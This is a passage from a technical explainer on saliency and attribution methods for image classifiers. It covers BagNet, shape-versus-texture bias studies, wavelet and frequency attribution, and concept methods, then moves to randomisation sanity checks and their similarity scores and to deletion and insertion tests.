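Other scalings have problems too. Dividing by the largest value gives the cloth scores between 0.90 and 1, so the map is bright all over, though this fairly shows where the evidence is. A colour scale shared by both images, from 0 to 2.45, makes the cloth map almost uniformly dark, so it appears to show no evidence. If all 49 cells contributed exactly 0.2, min-max scaling would divide by zero, and software that adds a tiny constant to the range to avoid this would produce a blank map. Counting the cells that supply half the logit distinguishes the two images without a colour scale, but it requires the unscaled contributions.

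### When a cell does not stand for its patch

The arithmetic is exact for the final grid but not for the photograph. Each layer of a CNN combines neighbouring positions, so by the last layer a single cell can draw on most or all of the image. The top-left cell's contribution therefore doesn't come from the top-left patch of cloth alone, and hiding one patch can change the contributions of many cells. Vision transformers mix positions too, and when the logit comes from a class token, there is no final sum over patches.

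Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a network without this problem. They started from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, and replaced many of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions. Each final cell then depends on a patch of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side, depending on the version. A linear layer computes logits for each patch, and the network averages them over the image, so each patch's contribution to every logit is known exactly.

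With patches of 33 pixels, BagNet has the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17 pixels, the figure is 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. A normal ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. BagNet loses some accuracy because it cannot take into account how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

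An exact map can still highlight unexpected evidence. For the tench, a large fish, BagNet often relied on fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the training photographs hold the fish up. Brendel and Bethge found this only by looking at the highest-scoring patches from many images, since a single heatmap would have shown just a bright region beside the fish.

They also replaced every patch logit with one if it exceeded a threshold and zero otherwise. For some thresholds, top-five accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points. So for BagNet, how much of the image supports a class matters more than how strongly each patch supports it. A heatmap that emphasises its brightest spot suggests that strength matters more.

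Some ordinary CNNs resemble BagNet more than others. Brendel and Bethge masked separated patches one at a time and then all together. For BagNet, the individual drops in the logit must add up to the joint drop if the patches are far enough apart. For VGG-16, an older CNN with 16 layers, the drops nearly added up when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but the patches interacted more strongly in deeper networks. VGG-16 also recognised images after a texture synthesis algorithm had scrambled their layout, though its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.4%. The 7 by 7 example is therefore a reasonable first approximation for VGG-16 and a worse one for more recent networks.

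### Shape, texture or colour

Even an exact map of contributions leaves out what the network found in each patch. Suppose one classifier recognises denim by its blue colour and another by its diagonal weave. On a photograph filled with denim, both may have 49 nearly equal contributions and therefore the same map. To tell them apart, one can change a property of the whole image and measure the effect:

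$$\text{effect of a property} = S_c(x) - S_c\big(T(x)\big)$$

where $T$ removes the property, for example by converting the photograph to greyscale. This would lower the logit of the first classifier and leave that of the second nearly unchanged. The formula is the same as for occlusion, except that it removes a kind of feature instead of a place.

The best-known experiment comparing reliance on shape and texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, an image-editing method based on a neural network, to give objects the texture of something else, such as elephant skin on a cat. They made 1,280 of these "cue conflict" images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category, and four CNNs classified the same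 images. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1%. The other three CNNs ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Training could change this. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and its share of shape answers rose to 81%. Local patches are also much less useful for classifying the repainted images. BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% on the repainted version, even when trained on it.

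Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment doesn't show that CNNs recognise objects by their texture, as many researchers had concluded from it for several years. The style transfer carried over colours and bits of outline along with the texture. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class an advantage in any network that adds up evidence over positions. As in the 7 by 7 example, weak evidence in 49 cells can outweigh stronger evidence in a few. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have pushed them towards shape.

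Burgert and colleagues instead removed one property at a time from 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an eye or a wheel. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

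| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT (trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

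They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that training matters a great deal, since the two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture.

The treatments differ in strength, which weakens the comparison between columns. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a filter almost identical to the one in the experiment left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Part of the reason the shuffle hurt the network's performance more may be that it removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture.

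Shuffling also adds lines where the pieces meet. In a control experiment with an 8 by 8 grid, drawing these lines over an intact photograph reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54.0% of its original accuracy, and a full shuffle reduced it to 6.9%. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91.1% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 34.7% after the shuffle. So a large part of the older network's apparent reliance on local shape could be a reaction to the lines.

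Comparisons down a column are safer because every network gets the same treatment, although the treatment's side effects may still affect an older network more. The same goes for comparisons between datasets. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five sets of aerial photographs, and reducing texture lowered accuracy substantially on all five. On most of their medical datasets, removing colour lowered accuracy the most. The networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape.

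Results also varied widely within ImageNet. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the 1,000 classes, but corn, zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall were among those that depended unusually little on local shape. These are mostly things that people would also recognise by a repeated pattern, and an average over ImageNet is a poor guide to how a network recognises them.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) continues the argument about the original experiment by showing that many cue conflict images are hard for anyone to recognise. In a study with 88 people, agreement about which texture an image contained was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. When CNNs could choose from all their classes instead of the 16 categories, they named the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%.

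Kim and colleagues also object to reporting shape preference as a ratio. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%, though the second is far better at both. They made separate images for 10 classes that people recognise by shape and 10 that they recognise by texture. CNNs trained on ImageNet identified an average of 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. These results show that the networks can use both cues, which a single ratio hides. They don't show which cue a network would use if both were available, because the two sets contain different classes.

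### Scoring patterns by their size

Suppression experiments require choosing a property first and finding a transformation that removes it cleanly. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the gradient methods but computes scores for wavelet coefficients rather than pixels. A wavelet coefficient measures how much an image varies at one scale and in one place.

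The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, uses averages and differences. Take a row of four pixels. Let $m$ be the average of all four, $D$ half the difference between the averages of the left pair and the right pair, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ half the difference within each pair. These four numbers are enough to rebuild the row:

$$x_1 = m + D + d_1,\quad x_2 = m + D - d_1,\quad x_3 = m - D + d_2,\quad x_4 = m - D - d_2$$

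| Row of pixels | $m$ | $D$ (coarse) | $d_1, d_2$ (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin stripes: 6, 2, 6, 2 | 4 | 0 | 2, 2 |
| Wide stripes: 6, 6, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 0, 0 |

For a photograph, the transform does the same over the whole grid, then repeats the process on the averages, so each level describes patterns about twice as large as the one before. It also separates horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.

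To score the coefficients, write the image as $x = W^{-1}(z)$, where $z$ contains the coefficients and $W^{-1}$ is the inverse transform. Then take the gradient with respect to $z$:

$$R(z) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c\big(W^{-1}(z)\big)}{\partial z}\right|$$

Wavelet scores can distinguish classifiers that have identical pixel maps. Suppose one classifier detects thin stripes with the logit $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ and another detects wide stripes with $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$. If the pixel map shows absolute gradients, as is usual, both classifiers get the same flat map, (1, 1, 1, 1). In terms of the wavelet coefficients, the first logit is $2d_1 + 2d_2$ and the second is $4D$, so the scores are all at the fine scale for the first classifier and all at the coarse scale for the second.

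The wavelet transform adds no information about the network, because the chain rule gives the wavelet gradients directly from the signed pixel gradients. The signs alone would have distinguished these two classifiers. The transform helps because it groups the pixel gradients into patterns before anyone takes absolute values. Since wavelet scores come from the same gradients, they have the weaknesses of the underlying gradient method. For instance, a component shared by all the logits can still distort them.

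Kasmi and colleagues use two refinements. One averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and they recommend it for finding important details within a scale. The other applies Integrated Gradients to the coefficients, usually with a zero baseline, and suits comparisons between scales. Adding up its scores at each scale gives a profile of the pattern sizes the network uses. On average over 1,000 ImageNet images, a standard ResNet relied more on fine scales than did three ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a classifier. This result agrees with earlier studies that filtered out frequencies directly.

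Scales are easiest to interpret when a pixel has a known physical size. In an aerial photograph with 20 centimetres per pixel, the finest scale covers details of about 20 to 40 centimetres. Kasmi and colleagues describe a classifier that found a solar panel in one aerial photograph but missed the same panel in a cleaner one. The pixel map did little to explain the difference, but the wavelet scores suggested that the classifier had relied on fine-scale noise that was missing from the second photograph. Adding the noise back and running the classifier again could confirm this.

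Wavelet attribution's advantage in numerical tests depends on the measure. Kasmi and colleagues used insertion and deletion, which track the class probability as features are restored or removed in order of importance, and subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. Over four networks, the two versions of wavelet attribution averaged 0.39 and 0.37, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM and 0.00 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. But these scores are not directly comparable, because the wavelet versions restored and removed coefficients, while the other methods used pixels. A few coarse coefficients restore a blurred version of the whole scene, while the same number of pixels restores only scattered dots. Wavelet attribution had no advantage on another measure, the correlation between the scores of a set of features and the drop in probability when they are removed. Its two versions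 averaged 0.21 and 0.17, compared with 0.23 for Integrated Gradients.

Kasmi and colleagues also found that the integrated version changed less than the averaged one when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. They suggest that even random networks favour coarse patterns. A profile dominated by coarse scales may therefore come partly from the architecture, so it would be useful to compare it with the profile of a randomised copy of the network.

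The size of a pattern isn't enough to identify it, since a knitted and a woven cloth with the same thread spacing could have similar scale profiles. The choice of wavelet also affects the interpretation, because Haar wavelets describe an image in terms of sharp jumps and smoother wavelets in terms of gradual variation. Kasmi and colleagues advise relying on the scale and the location, which don't depend on this choice.

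### Frequencies and concepts

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves that each cover the whole frame. This suits a regular weave, because a repeated pattern concentrates in the few frequencies that match its spacing. In *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models via Frequency-Domain Insights*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score these waves. They keep the network fixed and adjust the image by gradient descent to reduce the classification loss. They then apply the Fourier transform to the original and the adjusted image, and give high scores to the waves that the adjusted image preserves. In their tests, vision transformers classified 80% of ImageNet samples correctly using only 4% of the Fourier components.

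Liu and colleagues argue that using frequencies also solves the baseline problem, because setting a wave's power to zero removes it completely, while no pixel value means "nothing here". The argument has some merit, since a missing wave is a more natural idea than a missing pixel. But an image with most of its waves removed can be as unlike a network's training images as one with grey squares. The scores also can't show where the evidence is, because every wave extends over the whole image. This hardly matters for a cloth with the same texture throughout, but the evidence for a defect in one corner would be spread over many frequencies.

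Concept methods look for recurring patterns in the network's own features. CRAFT, from Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, takes many crops from images that the network assigns to one class and records the features of each crop at a chosen layer. It arranges these in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

$$A \approx UW^{T}$$

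Each column of $W$ is a combination of features, called a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept a crop contains. CRAFT then varies these amounts at random and measures how much of the output's variation depends on each concept. Finally, it applies a saliency method such as Grad-CAM to the amount of each concept instead of the logit, which gives one map per concept.

A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed only where the important region was. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which Fel and colleagues interpreted as dirt and ski trousers. Both are common in photographs of people with shovels. In tests with people, CRAFT helped participants predict a network's answers better than ordinary saliency maps did in two of three tasks.

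People chose the names "dirt" and "ski trousers" by looking at the crops with the most of each concept, so the names are interpretations and could be wrong. On a photograph of cloth, such crops might all show the same cloth, and the concept could be its colour, weave or sheen. The concepts also depend on the layer, because later layers merge features that earlier ones keep apart. Fel and colleagues deal with this by splitting an unclear concept into smaller ones at an earlier layer, but someone still has to decide which concepts are unclear. More than one factorisation can also fit the same features, so the concepts are not unique even for a single layer.

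## Randomisation checks and the similarity scores behind them

A saliency map can help someone inspect a classifier only if it depends on what the classifier has learned. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier, yet its output can look strikingly like a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this comparison to argue that visual inspection is a poor way to judge saliency maps, and proposed two tests that soon became standard.

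### The two tests of 2018

The weight test compares maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after some or all of its weights have become random numbers. In its main version, the cascade, Adebayo and colleagues went through these steps:

1. Compute the map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
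3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others, to find out which layers a map depended on.

For the label test, a network was trained on shuffled labels, which had no relation to the images, until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On new images it could only guess. If a method gives this network the same maps as a properly trained one, the maps can't explain how images relate to their labels.

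For ImageNet photographs, they used Inception v3, a large CNN, and randomised it in 17 stages. They also used two smaller models, a CNN and a network without convolutions, both trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They ran the label test only on these two models.

The best-known failure was Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each unit on the way back through the network. This gives crisper pictures than the plain gradient.

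| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but most of the digit still had positive scores |

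Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, also hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues separately tested a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM passed and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map values. With signs kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the maps remained similar. Grad-CAM's pass also depended on the choice of similarity score. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM and the two methods that failed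 had the highest structural similarity to their original maps.

### Scoring the similarity of two maps

Researchers have not agreed on one score. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations, sorted their metrics into 41 groups and found no standard protocol.

Write the two maps as lists of scores, $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $b_1,\dots,b_n$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. Cosine similarity and the Pearson correlation are

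$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}, \qquad r(a,b) = \cos(a - \bar a,\; b - \bar b)$$

The Pearson correlation between two saliency maps is their cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, was designed for comparing pictures. It combines the means, the variances $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ and the covariance $s_{ab}$:

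$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\bar a\bar b + C_1)(2s_{ab} + C_2)}{(\bar a^2 + \bar b^2 + C_1)(s_a^2 + s_b^2 + C_2)}$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results. Adebayo and colleagues also used HOG similarity, which correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Top-pixel overlap is the share of one map's highest-scoring pixels that are also among the other's. If the top 10% of pixels in two maps are unrelated, the expected overlap is 0.10. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared pixels by the number selected in at least one map, so its chance level here is about 0.05.

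These scores can disagree completely about nearly flat maps. The table gives typical results for two maps like the cloth's, each with 49 values, where all 98 values are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0.19 and 0.21. The SSIM calculation treats the whole grid as one window and uses the usual constants for scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | Original maps | After min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|
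| Cosine | 0.999 | about 0.75 |
| SSIM | 0.93 | about 0.01 |
| Pearson | about 0 | about 0 |
| Spearman | about 0 | about 0 |
| Overlap of the top 5 cells | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

The cosine is high because all the values are positive and close to 0.2. For unrelated maps with the same mean and variance, it is roughly the squared mean divided by the sum of the squared mean and the variance:

$$\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.000033} \approx 0.999, \qquad \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.083} \approx 0.75$$

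The second calculation uses a mean of ½ and a variance of 1/12, which are about right once the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Min-max scaling cannot affect the Pearson correlation, because it does not depend on the mean or the size of the variation. With only 49 values, however, two unrelated maps can easily have a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2.

Both results are correct. The cosine is high because both maps spread the evidence over the whole image, while the Pearson correlation is near zero because their small bumps are unrelated. For a global texture task, a researcher who got these two maps before and after randomising the weights could report that the method failed badly, using the cosine, or passed perfectly, using the Pearson correlation.

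*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) presents a small vision transformer for medical images that produces its own saliency map, with one score for each patch in a 14 by 14 grid. Angelakis randomised all the weights and compared the maps before and after, using 28 images per method.

| Method | Cosine | Spearman | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
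| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The built-in map hardly changed by cosine, although its top patches overlapped no more than chance would predict. This can happen because, by the same formula, two unrelated maps have a cosine of 0.963 if their scores typically differ from the mean by about a fifth of the mean. Angelakis rightly concludes that cosine alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values. But he also describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on every measure, which is inconsistent with his results, where it has the lowest cosine but the second-highest overlap. RISE is the most sensitive method by overlap but among the least sensitive by cosine, probably because even pixels without influence get a positive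 RISE score.

Pearson and rank correlations can also diverge. When *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the cascade on another vision transformer, the Pearson correlations with the original maps were higher than the rank correlations. This may be because a few very bright patches can dominate a Pearson correlation but have little effect on a rank correlation.

Interpreting a similarity score requires a chance level suited to the type of map. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise and got average scores within 0.005 of zero on all four measures. Noise is a reasonable comparison for speckled gradient maps, but it doesn't show how similar two unrelated smooth maps would be.

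*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful set of comparisons. Its method, SEAMS, searches for a small mask of pixels that preserves a model's output when other content replaces the rest of the image. The masks can look like the output of an edge detector, so the researchers randomised every weight of the model and repeated the search on 100 ImageNet photographs. The new masks had a Pearson correlation of 0.278 with the originals, a cosine similarity of 0.357 and an IoU of 0.042. Two unrelated masks that each covered 8% of the image would have an IoU of about 0.04.

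Repeating the search from another random starting point on an unchanged model gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, so the choice of starting point doesn't explain the drop to 0.278. But 0.278 is close to the correlation between masks from two different trained architectures, so a correlation this low doesn't show that a model is random.

### Why some maps barely change

Multiplying by the input is one cause, since gradient times input and Integrated Gradients can give black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect by multiplying images by random vectors instead of gradients. They found that the image's structure dominated the result, especially when much of the image was zero.

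Multiplying random maps by the input can make their absolute values correlate. If a white digit covers a fifth of a black image and we multiply the image by two independent sets of normally distributed random numbers, the Pearson correlation between the two products is zero on average. After taking absolute values, it is about 0.58, because both maps are zero on the background and positive on the digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map regardless of the weights. When they ran the checks on text models, the conclusions from images did not transfer directly.

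The architecture can also produce a recognisable picture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter $w$ that sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output $l$ at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions with a positive response and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, all nine values of $a$ are equal, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. Even a random filter therefore traces edges. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a similar remnant in the cascade results of SmoothGrad, which averages a map over noisy copies of the image. As the weights became random, a clear map turned into something like the output of a noisy edge detector.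 Edges occur throughout a photograph of woven cloth, so a map like this could easily pass for evidence that the network had learned the weave.

Some methods discard the information from later layers on the way back. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward rule, including several versions of LRP and Guided Backpropagation. In their experiments, the maps of all these methods except DeepLIFT were independent of the weights in later layers. The mathematics is easiest to follow for rules that multiply by a matrix without negative entries at each layer. Suppose two different sets of later layers send back the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each earlier layer multiplies the signal by

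$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Layers passed | First signal | Second signal | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.949 |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | 0.999 |
| 3 | (13, 8) | (8, 5) | 0.99998 |

After three layers the signals have almost the same direction, so they give almost the same map after scaling. Replacing $M$ with a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) would keep the two signals at right angles through any number of layers. Negative weights preserve the difference because they let contributions cancel.

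SplitLRP, from *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026), has the same weakness. It rewrites a trained network as the difference between two networks without negative weights, then applies LRP to the result. As a check, Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three layers of VGG-16.

| Method | HOG | Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
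| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| SplitLRP, starting version at layer 7 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |

SplitLRP ranked the pixels in almost the same order before and after randomisation. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this to the way signals grow through layers without negative weights, which leaves changes in the last layers with almost no effect. When similarity is measured by SSIM, however, DeepLIFT changed least. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores, but SSIM also changes when the scores are stretched, so two maps can have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a much lower SSIM.

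They also report that their other two methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, depend on the weights more strongly than every baseline, particularly when measured by Spearman correlation and SSIM. Their table supports this only for SSIM. The two methods' Spearman correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.73, compared with 0.08 for gradient times input.

### When a correct map should stay similar

The tests assume that a good map must change when the model does. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that this depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network uses the digit, and a random network responds to it too, so a correct method could highlight it in both cases. ImageNet photographs often have a similar problem because they show one centred object.

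They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network should look somewhere else:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST images and trained a CNN to detect the deletion. On intact digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random CNN.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each network.
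- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 77%. Its maps highlighted the relevant photograph, while the maps of an untrained ResNet-18 covered both.

The plain gradient also gave accurate maps on the digit-and-shape and photograph-pair tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these results to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation. They suspect the randomisation test is too weak to distinguish between methods once the task is suitable.

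They show example maps but report no similarity scores, and this evidence does not overturn the original failure. Guided Backpropagation can depend on training in one task and still be useless for telling a trained network from a random one in another. Both results are also compatible with the analysis by Sixt and colleagues, because training on a new task changes the early layers as well as the late ones, and a method that ignores the late layers can still respond to the early ones.

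A photograph of cloth is an extreme case of their objection. If the trained network adds up evidence from the whole weave, its correct saliency map is nearly flat. A random network also responds to threads everywhere, so its correct map may be nearly flat too. The two maps would then be very similar even though the method is not at fault.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raises a different problem, this one with the cascade. Randomising the top layers leaves the activations below them unchanged, and a channel with large activations will probably still have a large effect on the output. If one channel has an activation of 10 and another has an activation of 1, and both get new weights from the same normal distribution, the first still makes the larger contribution in absolute value about 94% of the time. A faithful map of the partly random network should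 therefore still highlight many of the same places.

This objection weakens conclusions from the early stages of a cascade and from tests that randomise only a few top layers, such as the one on SplitLRP. It matters less once every layer is random, as in the X-ray example.

### Why passing is easy

A method that returned fresh random noise every time would pass the randomisation check, so low similarity alone doesn't show that a method is good. The 2022 paper on top-down randomisation makes this point about uninformative maps in general and argues that the test can't rank methods by quality. Noisy maps have an advantage over smooth ones because their pixels match those of any other map only by chance.

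Researchers can also modify a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the labels compete for each pixel by comparing gradients for all the logits and setting irrelevant scores to zero. With this change, gradient times input and LRP both pass. The paper gives some theoretical support for the idea and suggests that it may improve the maps, but passing the checks can't show that it does. The paper also calls for subtler checks, because randomising a layer or training on corrupted labels disrupts a network so much.

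On some tasks every method passes the randomisation check, so the check doesn't help in choosing between them. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised all the weights of a small network trained on synthetic images, and the maps of all the methods it compared broke down completely.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that speckle has less influence on the result. The other replaces the similarity score with a comparison of the map's complexity before and after full randomisation. They expected complexity to rise because a random network's map should be less orderly. This expectation is doubtful for a global texture task, because a correct map of the trained network can already be spread over the whole image.

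Failing a randomisation check is strong evidence against a saliency method if a correct map would have changed and the similarity score would have detected the change. In that case, the method's maps can't show what the randomised layers had learned, however sensible they look. If a correct map would be flat both before and after randomisation, or if the score is high for any two smooth maps, the failure may be due to the test rather than the method.

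A pass shows only that the map depends in some way on the weights. A map can pass and still highlight the wrong pixels, change for irrelevant reasons or be mostly noise. Grad-CAM's pass in 2018 is therefore a reason not to discard it, but not evidence that a bright patch on a Grad-CAM map of cloth marks part of the weave that the classifier relied on.

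## Tests that remove the highlighted pixels

If a bright patch on a saliency map marks something the classifier relied on, removing that patch from the image should lower the classifier's output. Tests based on this idea need no hand-drawn boxes. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that scoring maps against boxes can penalise a correct map. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a map that highlights the road is correct, but the highlighted area falls outside the box around the car.

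### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues compute the deletion score of a map as follows:

1. Record the probability of the class on the intact image.
2. Set the pixels with the highest saliency to zero and record the probability again.
3. Continue in order of saliency until no pixels are left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

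In the deletion test, a low area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels, most salient first, so a high area is good.

Suppose an image has four regions, A to D, and a map ranks them in that order. The table gives the class probability as we remove the regions, first in the map's order and then in reverse.

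| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

To get the area, add up the values, counting the first and last at half weight, and divide by the number of steps:

$$\frac{0.45 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0}{4} \approx 0.24, \qquad \frac{0.45 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0}{4} \approx 0.66$$

The map's deletion score is 0.24. Its insertion score is 0.66 if the fill is the same, because restoring A, B, C and D in turn gives the values in the second row in reverse order. Many papers report the difference between the two scores, which is about 0.42 here.

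On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727 for RISE, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps get better deletion scores, while more spread-out maps get better insertion scores because they restore more of the secondary evidence early. It attributes RISE's good insertion scores to this effect.

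### Fill and step size

Every fill adds its own features to the image. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval region on a plain canvas might make a classifier predict a balloon. They therefore use a blurred canvas for insertion, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

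The choice of fill can matter more than the choice of method. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with three fills. The average deletion score of Integrated Gradients was 0.156 with black, 0.175 with the mean colour and 0.227 with a blurred copy of the image. Changing the fill also reversed some rankings. The method MDA had a better insertion score than the paper's own method, AHA, with black (0.577 against 0.569), but AHA had the better score with blur (0.666 against 0.656).

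Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, fill the gap with content from a generative model instead. In principle, this estimates the classifier's average output over everything that could plausibly have been in the missing region $r$, given the rest of the image:

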